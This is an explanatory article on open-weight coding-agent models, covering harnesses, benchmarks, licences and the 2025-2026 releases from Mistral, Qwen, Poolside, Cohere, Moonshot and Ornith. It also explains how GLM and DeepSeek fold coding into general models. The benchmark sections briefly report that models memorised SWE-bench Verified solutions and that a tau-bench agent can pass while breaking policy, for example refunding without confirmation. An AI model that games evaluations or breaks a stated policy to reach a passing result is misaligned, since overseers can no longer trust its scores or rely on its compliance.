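# Open-weight coding-agent models: narrow tools or general agents?

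## What is a coding-agent model, and why ask whether it is narrow?

A coding-agent model is a large language model trained to carry out software tasks by exploring a project's files, changing the code, and running commands and tests until the task is done. Language models, which most people know as chatbots, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In a coding agent, some of that text consists of commands. A program around the model runs them on a computer and feeds the results back as new input.

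Several developers publish such models as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters, or "weights", subject to a licence. Some developers release a separate model trained mainly for software work, called a coding-agent variant, alongside a general-purpose model from the same base, called its general sibling. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one such variant, whose general sibling is Qwen3-Next.

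### One bug report, step by step

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Part of it sorts equations by type before solving them. That code used to classify an equation as a sum of even powers whenever its degree was above three and its coefficients were all 1, without checking that the powers matched. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) uses the fix for this bug to illustrate how its system edits a file. The paper prints only the edit, so the other steps described here follow the usual pattern of the runs it analyses.

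The model's first input contains the bug report, a list of available commands, and an instruction to write a short piece of reasoning followed by one command. The model typically begins by writing a small script that reproduces the bug, or by searching the project for names that occur in the report. It opens the relevant 3,093-line file in a viewer that shows at most 100 lines at once. It writes that the code needs a check that all powers are the same, and issues a command that replaces lines 404 to 407. If the new lines had contained a syntax error, a syntax checker would have discarded them and returned an error message. The model then runs its script or the project's tests. If something fails, the failure message goes into the next input, and the model edits again. The loop ends when the model issues a command to submit. The full record of messages, commands and results is called a trajectory.

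Retrying is normal. The checker rejected at least one edit in just over half of Yang and colleagues' runs with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps. Runs have since grown much longer. While the Qwen team trained one of its specialist models, the average rose from 50 turns to 130.

The weights only determine what text is likely to come next, given the input so far, so they cannot open a file themselves. The harness (many papers call it a "scaffold") is the software that acts on this text. It extracts the command, runs it, formats the output, trims old history so the input does not overflow, and enforces limits on time or cost. The tools are the commands the harness offers, here search, open and edit, plus the ordinary Linux shell.

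A harness also carries written instructions. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) reproduces the prompt for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small harness. The prompt directs the model to inspect the repository, reproduce the issue where possible, change only the source files the task needs, and run any visible tests. So some of what looks like a model's own working method may be a procedure that a person wrote.

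The harness's effect is clearest when the weights stay fixed. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks. It solved 2.67% when a retrieval program picked out some files and the model wrote a patch in one go, 11% when it could act repeatedly through a plain Linux shell, and 18% when it had the purpose-built search and editing commands. Those scores are old for this field, but the effect can still be large. The Qwen team reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores on one set of bug-fixing tasks stayed within one percentage point of each other across three harnesses, but that on a set of command-line tasks it scored 36.2% in one harness and 25.8% in another. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that work through a command line, concludes that a score reflects the whole configuration, including the machine on which the commands run, and that crediting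 any one component requires a separate comparison.

Yang and colleagues define an agent as a language model that interacts with an environment by repeatedly taking actions and receiving feedback. By that definition, a model's weights are not an agent until someone connects them to a harness. But a developer can train the weights for that role, and this training distinguishes a coding-agent model from any other language model that knows Python.

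Code completion, the older use of language models in programming, requires much less of the model. The model receives the text before and after a gap and fills the gap. A person decides where the gap is, reads the suggestion, accepts or deletes it, runs the program and works out what went wrong. Completion usually concerns a few lines or one function, whereas the SymPy repair is repository-level editing, in which the model must first find the right place among all the project's files. The same weights can serve both purposes, as in Qwen3-Coder-Next, which supports gap-filling as well as agent work. The difference therefore lies in who runs the loop, and a user can change that without changing the model.

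### The stages of training

Pretraining, the longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Mid-training continues this training on a chosen mixture of data, such as one with many whole code repositories. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate selected examples of good answers or trajectories. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model acts over many steps in an environment, and training rewards it according to the result. The reward generally comes from a verifier, which consists of tests or other automatic checks of whether the model completed the task. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, or of several specialists, as the Qwen team did when it merged four expert models into one.

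Software suits this kind of training because solutions are easy to verify by running tests. Most of the argument about narrowness depends on transfer, which is whether skill acquired this way improves performance on a kind of task that was absent from the training.

### What the benchmarks ask for

Four families of tests supply most of the numbers in this field. Three of them have changed or lost standing within the past year.

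*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs a real issue, such as a bug report or feature request, with the change that human developers made to resolve it. The model gets the issue text and the project as it stood before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. Its change counts as a solution only if it passes every test in two groups, neither of which the model sees. The first group contains tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second contains tests that already pass, to catch changes that break something else. The best model in 2023 solved 1.96% of the problems.

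SWE-bench Verified is a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench that OpenAI published in 2024, after software engineers had screened the original problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions. Scores on it became the standard figure in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it had stopped reporting them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three. The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems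 OpenAI selected, not to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still enough to make small differences between the top scores meaningless.

The audit also found contamination: models had trained on the benchmark's problems and solutions, which are on the public internet. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or verbatim details of the problem for at least some tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The scores are still usable as a historical record, or for comparing models within one study that holds the tasks and the harness fixed. Even those comparisons need some caution, because one model may have seen more of the answers than another.

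*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, was meant to be harder and cleaner. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, some of them private code from start-ups. Its tasks may take a professional hours or days and often involve several files. The scoring is the same, with new tests to pass and old ones to keep passing. OpenAI at first recommended it as the replacement. On the public portion of 731 tasks, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and reject good work, while others have poor coverage and let incomplete fixes through.

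Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work at the command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The 89 tasks in version 2.0 include security, system administration, data science and scientific computing as well as software engineering. The score is the share of tasks for which the final state passes the tests.

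Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable, so a score means little without its version number. For version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one database language while its tests required another. Version 3.0 introduced a much harder set of 74 tasks. Some have little to do with programming and require files such as music scores, engineering drawings or business decisions. Terminal-Bench reports that Anthropic's Fable 5, run in the company's Claude Code harness, scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and reset the time limits. Terminal-Bench describes these as breaking changes that require new runs.

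The last of the four, *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), has no programming tasks. The model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has functions for looking up and changing records, and it must follow a written policy, for instance on which orders a customer may still cancel. It passes only if a program finds at the end that the database matches the single correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass despite violating the policy, for example by processing a refund without first asking for confirmation. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025).

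Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability. Programmers often care whether at least one of *k* attempts works, because tests will pick out the good one. A customer gets one attempt. Their measure, written pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If a task has *n* trials and *c* successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

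where the average runs over tasks. Take a task on which an agent succeeds in six trials out of eight. Its chance on a single attempt is 75%, and its chance of succeeding twice running is 15/28, or about 54%. In the original experiments GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

### Three senses of "narrow"

Some proposals for governing AI would permit narrow AI tools and restrict general systems that act autonomously. Much software is easy to classify under such a rule. A program that marks suspicious spots on an X-ray, for example, is tool-like because it does one limited kind of task, and people choose the goal and decide what to do with the result. An agentic system, by contrast, pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and carrying out actions.

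A coding agent is specialised by subject and autonomous in operation. A person supplies the bug report and may review the fix, but the model selects every search, edit and command in between. It works through a shell that can also install software, start programs and reach other machines. The people who build these systems describe them differently. The Qwen team presents its model as specialised for coding agents, while the full title of *OpenHands* (2024), which describes a widely used harness, refers to AI software developers as "generalist agents".

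Part of the disagreement comes from the word "narrow", which can describe a model's training data, its competence or its use.

Training data is narrow when it consists mostly of one kind of material. The data behind coding-agent variants is less narrow than you might expect from the name. Qwen3-Coder-Next is specialised for coding, but it started from a general pretrained base, and its mid-training mixture included web text on mathematics and education. The Qwen team also limited the share of synthetic data because too much of it can leave a model over-specialised.

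A model is narrowly competent if it performs well on one kind of task and poorly on others. Knowing what a coding model was trained on is not enough to establish this, because skills may transfer. The model has to be tested on tasks outside software, such as those in τ-bench, and preferably compared with a general model built from the same base, since its ability to handle airline bookings might come entirely from that base.

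Whether a model's use is narrow depends on how people deploy it. A company can give a highly capable general model one repository, no network access and an instruction to fix bugs, which makes its use narrow without changing its weights. The provider of a hosted service can hold customers to such limits, but whoever runs downloaded weights chooses the harness, tools and instructions, and can replace them at any time.

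## Which open-weight models are built specifically as coding agents?

Until 2025, an open-weight code model was usually a completion model. Meta's Code Llama and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-Coder appeared in 2023. The BigCode research project's StarCoder2, Mistral AI's Codestral and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder followed in 2024. Their developers trained them on large collections of source code and tested them mainly on short, self-contained problems, such as writing one function from a description. People connected these models to harnesses, but the models had little training in using tools to work through a repository.

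In 2025, developers began to train open models on the whole loop of searching, editing and testing code. When Qwen launched Qwen3-Coder, it explained that most work on code generation concentrated on competition-style problems. Qwen wanted to apply reinforcement learning to a broader set of real programming tasks, including long ones that a model has to solve by using tools over many turns. Developers also tended to release new models with a harness ready to install, and their announcements led with SWE-bench Verified results.

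The developer of each model below publishes its weights as a separate model and presents that model as made for agentic software work. This section excludes general models that companies also promote for coding, such as Muse Spark. Meta published Muse Spark's weights in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Meta Releases Open-Weight Muse Spark Model For Coding, Agentic Tasks*.

### The releases of 2025

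Mistral released Devstral as a research preview in May 2025. The company developed the model with All Hands AI, which makes the OpenHands harness, and based it on its own general model, Mistral Small 3.1. Devstral has 24 billion parameters, few enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card or a Mac with 32 GB of memory. The Decoder's *Mistral launches Devstral Small 24B, a new open source LLM for coding* reports Mistral's claim that Devstral beat the far larger DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified.

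Qwen3-Coder came out on 22 July 2025. Its largest version, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, has 480 billion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Parts of its network consist of 160 parallel "experts", and a small routing component picks eight for each token. All 480 billion parameters still have to fit in memory, but the computation per token is closer to that of a 35-billion-parameter model. Models that use all their parameters for every token, such as Devstral, are called dense.

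Qwen pretrained the model on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and says it preserved the model's general and mathematical abilities. It used the older Qwen2.5-Coder to clean and rewrite noisy data. For reinforcement learning, it built a system that could run 20,000 environments in parallel on Alibaba's cloud. An environment is an isolated computing set-up for one attempt at a task. Training requires a great many attempts, and each needs its own environment because the model changes files and may break things.

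Two research models released the same year did not become product lines. The Agentica project and Together AI made DeepSWE-Preview by training Alibaba's general model Qwen3-32B on software tasks using only reinforcement learning. Meta trained its Code World Model, which also has 32 billion parameters, partly on records of what happens inside a Python program as it runs.

Mistral announced two successors to Devstral in December 2025 (Mistral AI, *Introducing*, 2025). It reported that Devstral 2, with 123 billion parameters, scored 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and that Devstral Small 2, with 24 billion, scored 68.0%. The smaller model runs on consumer hardware, whereas Devstral 2 needs at least four data-centre GPUs.

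Mistral advertised Devstral 2 as eight times smaller than Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, based on total parameters. But Devstral 2 is dense, so it uses all its parameters for every token, almost four times the 32 billion that Kimi K2 activates. Devstral 2 needs less memory, but it isn't necessarily cheaper to run.

Mistral also paid an outside annotation company to have people compare models on tasks in Cline, a third-party harness. Devstral 2 won 42.8% of its comparisons with DeepSeek V3.2 and lost 28.6%, but the annotators clearly preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Devstral 2. Mistral did not disclose in the announcement which model either Devstral started from or how it trained them.

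### The releases of 2026

Qwen3-Coder-Next, from early 2026, has 80 billion parameters but activates only 3 billion per token, less than a tenth as many as its predecessor. VentureBeat described it as a specialised model that aims for high agentic performance at a low running cost. It is one of the few releases with a true general-purpose counterpart, Qwen3-Next.

Poolside, a San Francisco start-up, trains its Laguna models from scratch for agentic coding, so there is no general base model to compare them with. *Introducing Laguna XS.2 and Laguna M.1*, by the company's founders, Kant and Warner, announced two models in April 2026. Poolside published the weights of the smaller one, XS.2 (33 billion parameters, 3 billion active), at once and those of M.1 (225 billion, 23 billion active) later. In July it added Laguna S 2.1, which has 118 billion parameters (8 billion active) and accepts up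 to a million tokens of input. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* reports that Poolside pitched the model as a Western answer to DeepSeek and Qwen.

Three more developers released coding agents in June 2026. The first was the Canadian company Cohere, with North Mini Code (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active). Cohere's *Introducing North Mini Code* (2026) reports that code made up 70% of the tokens the model learned from in the first round of supervised fine-tuning, with 43% from examples of agentic tool use and 27% from programming problems with a single answer. The rest covered reasoning and instruction following in many domains. In the second round, the share of code was 61%. Although Cohere describes the model as designed for software engineering, between 30% and 39% of the data in this late stage of training was not code. The company then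 used reinforcement learning on software and terminal tasks. It had more than 70,000 tasks with automatic checks, from about 5,000 repositories.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, followed within days with Kimi K2.7 Code. It is the largest model here, with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Moonshot built it from the general model Kimi K2.6, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.7 Code*. The company says the new version is better than K2.6 at long software tasks and uses about 30% fewer tokens to reason before it answers.

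Ornith-1.0 came from a developer with no general model of its own. *Ornith-1.0* (2026), a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describes it as the first model release from DeepReinforce, which now publishes as Ornith AI. The company took two open models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and trained them further for coding, producing four sizes from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. According to Ornith AI's *Ornith-1.0-35B*, reinforcement learning taught the model to produce both solutions and the scaffold that guides its attempts at them.

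The second-generation model, Ornith-1.5, also proposes new tasks for its own reinforcement learning, according to the Ornith Team's *Ornith-1* (2026). It dates from August 2026 at the earliest, since the team compares it with Meta's Muse Glimmer, which came out that month.

Small models have quickly caught up with larger ones. Qwen's model card for Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B reports a score of 38.7% on SWE-Bench Pro. Eleven months later, Cohere Labs' *North-Mini-Code-1.0* reported 40.2% for a model with one sixteenth of the parameters. The 1.5-point gap means nothing, because different people ran the two tests and many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, but the difference in size is too large to dismiss for those reasons. Work that recently required a server full of graphics processors can now run on a single workstation.

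| Model | Date | Parameters (active per token) | Starting model | Licence | Companion harness | Developer's account of agentic training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral | May 2025 | 24B (all) | Mistral Small 3.1 | Apache 2.0 | OpenHands | Training on real GitHub issues |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | July 2025 | 480B (35B) | Qwen's own pretraining | Apache 2.0 | Qwen Code | Reinforcement learning on long tasks, with 20,000 parallel environments |
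| Devstral 2 | December 2025 | 123B (all) | Undisclosed at launch | Modified MIT with a revenue limit | Mistral Vibe | None at launch |
| Devstral Small 2 | December 2025 | 24B (all) | Undisclosed at launch | Apache 2.0 | Mistral Vibe | None at launch |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Early 2026 | 80B (3B) | Qwen3-Next base | Apache 2.0 | Qwen Code | Several specialist models, distilled into one |
| Laguna XS.2 | April 2026 | 33B (3B) | Poolside's own pretraining | Apache 2.0 | pool | Reinforcement learning inside pool |
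| Laguna M.1 | April 2026, weights later | 225B (23B) | Poolside's own pretraining | Apache 2.0 | pool | Reinforcement learning inside pool |
| North Mini Code | June 2026 | 30B (3B) | Cohere's own pretraining | Apache 2.0 | OpenCode | Two rounds of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on software and terminal tasks |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | June 2026 | 1T (32B) | Kimi K2.6 | Modified MIT | Kimi Code | Optimisation for long software tasks; no method given |
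| Ornith-1.0 | June 2026 | 9B, 31B, 35B and 397B | Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 | MIT | None of its own | Reinforcement learning on the scaffold and the solution together |
| Laguna S 2.1 | July 2026 | 118B (8B) | Poolside's own pretraining | OpenMDW-1.1 | pool | Reinforcement learning inside pool |
| Ornith-1.5 | August 2026 or later | 9B, 35B and 397B | Not stated | MIT | None of its own | As Ornith-1.0, with tasks that the model proposes |

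### What the licences allow

Most of these models use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. Both let anyone use, change and sell the models if they keep the copyright and licence notices. Some earlier code models had stricter licences. Mistral did not allow commercial use of Codestral when it released the weights, and Meta restricted the Code World Model to non-commercial research.

Devstral 2 is the main exception. Mistral calls its licence "modified MIT" and describes both new models as permissively licensed. Willison (2025), in *Devstral 2*, quotes the modification, which bars people from using any rights under the licence if their company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. The limit also covers modified versions and combined works that include the model, whoever supplies them.

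The threshold is equivalent to about $240 million a year, which allows most small firms to use the model but excludes most well-known ones. Because the test covers a single month, a seasonal business could gain and lose the right within a year. The test also mentions employers, so on a literal reading, a bank's engineer couldn't use the model even for a hobby project. Devstral Small 2 has none of these limits, which may matter more to a large company than the four-point difference between the two models' scores.

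Kimi K2.7 Code also has a "modified MIT" licence, according to the hosting company Featherless AI's listing, *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026). Moonshot's terms may differ from Mistral's because each developer writes its own modification, so prospective users have to read each one. Poolside moved its newer models to OpenMDW, a Linux Foundation licence designed for AI models, and says in *Introducing Laguna XS 2.1* that it hopes the licence will make open releases legally simpler.

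A developer who builds on someone else's weights also depends on the original licence. Willison checked this for Ornith-1.0 and concluded that its MIT release appears to be in order, because Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are both under Apache 2.0. Google had attached extra terms to earlier Gemma models. Permissive licences on general models have therefore let a newcomer produce a coding agent without paying for pretraining.

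The licences do not restrict these models to coding. Apache 2.0 and MIT do not limit the kind of work a model may be used for, and Mistral's clause concerns the size of the user's company. A user could, for example, have North Mini Code book travel without breaching its licence.

### Companion harnesses

Several developers publish a harness along with the weights. Qwen adapted Qwen Code from Gemini CLI, Google's open-source command-line agent, changing the prompts and the format the model uses to request tools. Mistral Vibe scans a project's file structure and version history, then lets the model search and edit files and run commands. Moonshot's harness is Kimi Code. Poolside ties model and harness together most closely. It says in *Foundation models built for agentic coding* that it trains all Laguna models by reinforcement learning inside its harness, pool.

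These pairings are recommendations. Qwen's launch post has instructions for running Qwen3-Coder in Anthropic's Claude Code and in Cline, and Mistral Vibe users can configure it to run other models. Cohere trained North Mini Code on examples from several harnesses and directs users to the open-source harness OpenCode, having built none of its own for the model.

Ornith AI also leaves the choice to the user. Its model card has set-up instructions for coding harnesses such as OpenHands and OpenCode, and for OpenClaw, a general personal assistant that can handle messages and errands as well as code. The card's sample tool call is a weather lookup for Paris. Toy examples like this are common in model cards, so it is weak evidence of what the model does well, but it does show that the developer expects people to connect the model to tools unrelated to software.

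The harness also determines how closely a person supervises the model. In Mistral Vibe, users decide which tools the model may use and whether each action needs their approval. With automatic approval on, the same model can run a whole task unattended.

### What the developers claim

Moonshot AI distinguishes coding from other work most clearly. *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) calls the model "purpose-built for coding tasks" and recommends K2.6 for writing, analysis and conversation because K2.6 has more rounded abilities. Moonshot sells both models and has little reason to understate what the newer one can do, so the advice is credible evidence that specialisation made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Moonshot gives no scores for writing or conversation, so the size of the decline is unknown.

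The same announcement reports gains in using outside tools and services. The score on MCP Atlas, a benchmark built around the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting models to such services), rose from 69.4 for K2.6 to 76.0. Scores on two other agentic benchmarks, one of them Moonshot's own, also rose by about 10% in relative terms. Moonshot attributes the improvement to stronger coding. That may be right, but the scores can't establish it because the company does not say whether the new training included tool use outside software.

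Qwen made a much broader claim a year earlier. It announced Qwen3-Coder as the best open model for agentic coding, browser use and tool use, with results comparable to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Browser use means operating websites by clicking and typing, and tool use need not involve programming. Qwen said it hoped people would use the model "anywhere across the digital world". It also said that reinforcement learning on code had improved other tasks, but didn't name them.

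Qwen's documents describe the model's browser use slightly differently. The launch post lists it separately from coding, while the model card groups it with "other foundational coding tasks". Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Cutting-Edge AI Coding Model Qwen3-Coder* makes a more modest claim than the launch post, calling the results in all three areas competitive. These claims are about the finished model and don't show how it learned to use a browser. It could have learned from the 30% of its pretraining data that wasn't code, or in later training that Qwen did not describe.

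Ornith AI has broadened its description of its models. It presented Ornith-1.0 as a family for "agentic coding" and listed only coding benchmarks on the model card. It now presents both generations as models for "agentic tasks" and also reports scores for web research, tool use and scientific questions. The later figures compare Ornith-1.0-9B with Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of the same size that is presumably its starting point. Ornith scored 43.1 and Qwen 21.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, they scored 44.8 and 41.5. The extra training doubled the command-line score without lowering the web-research score. Ornith AI ran these tests itself and has not published what the training contained, so the results are only suggestive.

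Cohere's claims are limited to software. Every benchmark in its announcement involves programming or the command line. In its human evaluation, people judged code explanations, edits, data visualisations and small projects written from scratch. Poolside makes slightly broader claims for Laguna S 2.1, recommending it for long research tasks as well as coding.

Some of the models also accept more than text. Devstral Small 2 takes images, and Mistral says it can power "multimodal agents", while the larger Devstral 2 handles only text. Kimi K2.7 Code takes images and video. Image input is useful for software work because a programmer may want to show the model a screenshot of a broken web page. It also removes one barrier to work outside software, because many everyday programs present their information only on a screen.

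In April 2026, four months after Devstral 2, Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, a 128-billion-parameter open-weight model that combines coding with reasoning and general instruction following. heise online reported in *Mistral AI* that this general model replaces Devstral 2, a specialized coding model.

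## Why do GLM, DeepSeek and others put coding into one general model?

DeepSeek moved coding into a general model long before Mistral did. In September 2024 it merged its chat model with its coding model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and released the result as DeepSeek-V2.5. Three months later the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a general model that led on coding-competition benchmarks.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University develop the GLM models, and they present coding as one part of a general model. *GLM-4.5* (2025) names tool use, reasoning and coding as the measure of a "truly generalist model". The team also trained its successor, GLM-5, for translation, role-play and ordinary conversation, although the subtitle of the *GLM-5* paper (2026) is "from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering". By the definition used here, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and the DeepSeek models this section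 covers from V2.5 onwards are general models with a great deal of coding in their training, not coding-agent variants.

Other developers are divided. Mistral and Meta now also offer general models for coding, while Moonshot and Qwen released separate coding models in 2026.

### How GLM combines the skills

The GLM-4.5 team emphasized coding early, giving extra weight in the second stage of pretraining to source code and to web pages about programming, mathematics and science. In mid-training, the team joined files from the same repository into single long inputs so that the model could learn how the files depend on one another, and added issues and the code changes linked to them. It then added synthetic reasoning for mathematics, science and programming contests, and finally long documents and synthetic agent trajectories.

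After that the team trained three experts, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Coding was split between the first two instead of having its own expert. The reasoning expert covered contest-style programming, and the agent expert covered repairing real repositories and searching the web. The team trained each expert first on a small set of worked examples, then with reinforcement learning.

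The experts then produced millions of sample answers and trajectories. The team discarded wrong answers where it could check them, and kept a tool-use trajectory only if it reached the expected final state. It then fine-tuned the base model on what remained, which produced a single model that had learned from all three experts. The team trained this model further with another round of reinforcement learning.

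To suit coding, the GLM team even changed how the model requests tools. Most systems write these requests in the JSON format, where many characters in program code need an extra escape character. The GLM team replaced JSON with a format based on tags, which lets code appear as it is. The change applies to every other tool as well, such as the weather lookup in the paper's example.

GLM-5 has about twice as many parameters, and its team used more software data. Mid-training included roughly 10 million pairs of issues and code changes, or 160 billion tokens after filtering. The main reinforcement learning took place in sequence instead of in parallel:

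1. The reasoning stage mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, in roughly equal shares.
2. The agentic stage used more than 10,000 software environments, together with terminal tasks and difficult web searches.
3. The general stage rewarded factual accuracy, a natural and empathetic style, and quality in tasks such as writing and translation.

A model trained this way can lose skills from one stage while learning those of the next. The GLM-5 team therefore finished with "cross-stage distillation", which used copies of the model saved at the end of earlier stages as teachers. The final model attempted tasks from a teacher's training set. Training raised the probability of each token to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the model did, and lowered it for the others.

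### How DeepSeek merges its specialists

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) divides the work more finely. DeepSeek trained separate specialists from one base model for mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It also covered writing and question answering. DeepSeek used data generated by the specialists to train a single model, then trained that model further with one stage of reinforcement learning that combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences.

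Software tasks were a minority of the agent tasks used for this reinforcement learning. DeepSeek lists 24,667 tasks for coding agents, 50,275 for search agents, 5,908 for solving problems by running code, and 4,417 general ones. To make the general tasks, an automated agent collected data on a subject such as travel, wrote a set of tools for querying it, and then wrote a problem with a program to check the answer. One example, which is hard to solve but easy for a program to check, asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant and follows spending rules that depend on the price of the second night's hotel.

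*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists and changes the way they become one model. DeepSeek trained more than ten teachers, in fields that include mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In place of the mixed reinforcement learning of V3.2, DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, in which the student model learns from its own attempts instead of from examples that the teachers wrote. The training minimises

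$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th expert and $w_i$ is that expert's weight. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the expert's.

Suppose the student is partway through a repair and can plausibly edit either the test file or the faulty source file. The student gives each option a probability of 50%, while the coding expert gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.95)$, or about 0.83. If training moves the student to 10% and 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02. The full calculation covers every token in the vocabulary at every position in the student's attempt. DeepSeek intends the student to follow the coding expert on programming tasks and the mathematics expert on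 mathematics.

DeepSeek kept this recipe for its next model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm after pretraining. The substantive changes at that stage were all in the data, with larger automated systems for creating tasks and environments. The model also accepts images, and DeepSeek says the model can use screenshots to check and correct its own work when building web pages and automating office tasks.

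| Model | Parameters (active per token) | What the developer trains first | How it becomes one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 355B (32B) | Experts for reasoning, agent tasks and chat | Fine-tuning on the experts' filtered outputs |
| GLM-5 | 744B (40B) | One model, in successive stages | Distillation from copies saved at earlier stages |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B (37B) | Specialists in six domains, plus writing and question answering | Training on the specialists' outputs, then mixed reinforcement learning |
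| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T (49B) | More than ten specialists | On-policy distillation |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B (8B when reading input, 16B when writing), plus 196B of lookup memory | Same recipe as V4 | On-policy distillation |

### Does merging make a model worse at coding?

Merging specialists into one model seems to lower performance slightly, but further training can mostly make up the loss. DeepSeek's most direct evidence comes from V3.2, where models trained on the specialists' data performed only marginally below the specialists, and reinforcement learning then effectively closed the gap. DeepSeek reports this for all domains together, so agentic coding may have lost somewhat more or less than the others.

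The GLM-5 team reports stable and significant gains in all four domains, including code, when it mixed them in the reasoning stage. The mixture therefore didn't stop the model from learning to program, but this doesn't show that mathematics helped with the programming, because the model was trained on both. A clean test would train two copies of one base model by the same amount, one on coding alone and the other on everything, and compare them on real repositories.

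DeepSeek has changed its account of mixed reinforcement learning. The V3.2 paper says that combining everything in one stage balanced the domains well and avoided the forgetting that comes from training in sequence. The V4 paper says that mixed reinforcement learning often degrades performance and that on-policy distillation avoids this problem. It makes this claim briefly and gives no figures, but DeepSeek had used the older method at full scale and chose to replace it, which suggests that the problem was real.

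The experimental model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gives a rough idea of what a developer can gain by specialising. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and penalised long answers less. Its rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, was 2701, against 2386 for the ordinary V3.2. But it also used almost twice as many tokens per problem (77,000 against 42,000), so the longer reasoning may explain much of the improvement. Contest problems are also self-contained, so the result is a poor guide to work in a repository.

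Comparisons between companies are no clearer. V3.2 scored 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, within a point of Devstral 2. However, annotators in Mistral's evaluation preferred Devstral 2 more often. At most, these results show that a large general model can perform about as well as a smaller dedicated one.

### Why developers merge

One explanation is that the skills overlap. Searching the web and repairing code both require an agent to plan, call tools, read the results and recover from mistakes. The GLM-4.5 team says that reinforcement learning on web search and software tasks also improved general tool use and command-line work.

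DeepSeek found otherwise. It compared V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose agent training used only search and code environments, with a version of V3.2 trained on DeepSeek's synthetic general tasks. Training on the general tasks substantially improved results on τ²-bench and two benchmarks of tool use through the Model Context Protocol, while training on only search and code improved none of the three. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since V3.2-Exp was a separate release rather than a second copy of the same starting model. But DeepSeek plotted its results, while the GLM-4.5 team gives no numbers with its claim. If the skills overlapped as much as the first explanation requires, DeepSeek would have had little reason to build 1,827 extra environments.

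Cost is probably the stronger reason for a company that hosts its own models. A separate coding version of V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, would need its own machines, and they would sit idle when demand shifted to other work. With a single model, the company can use the same machines for all its users.

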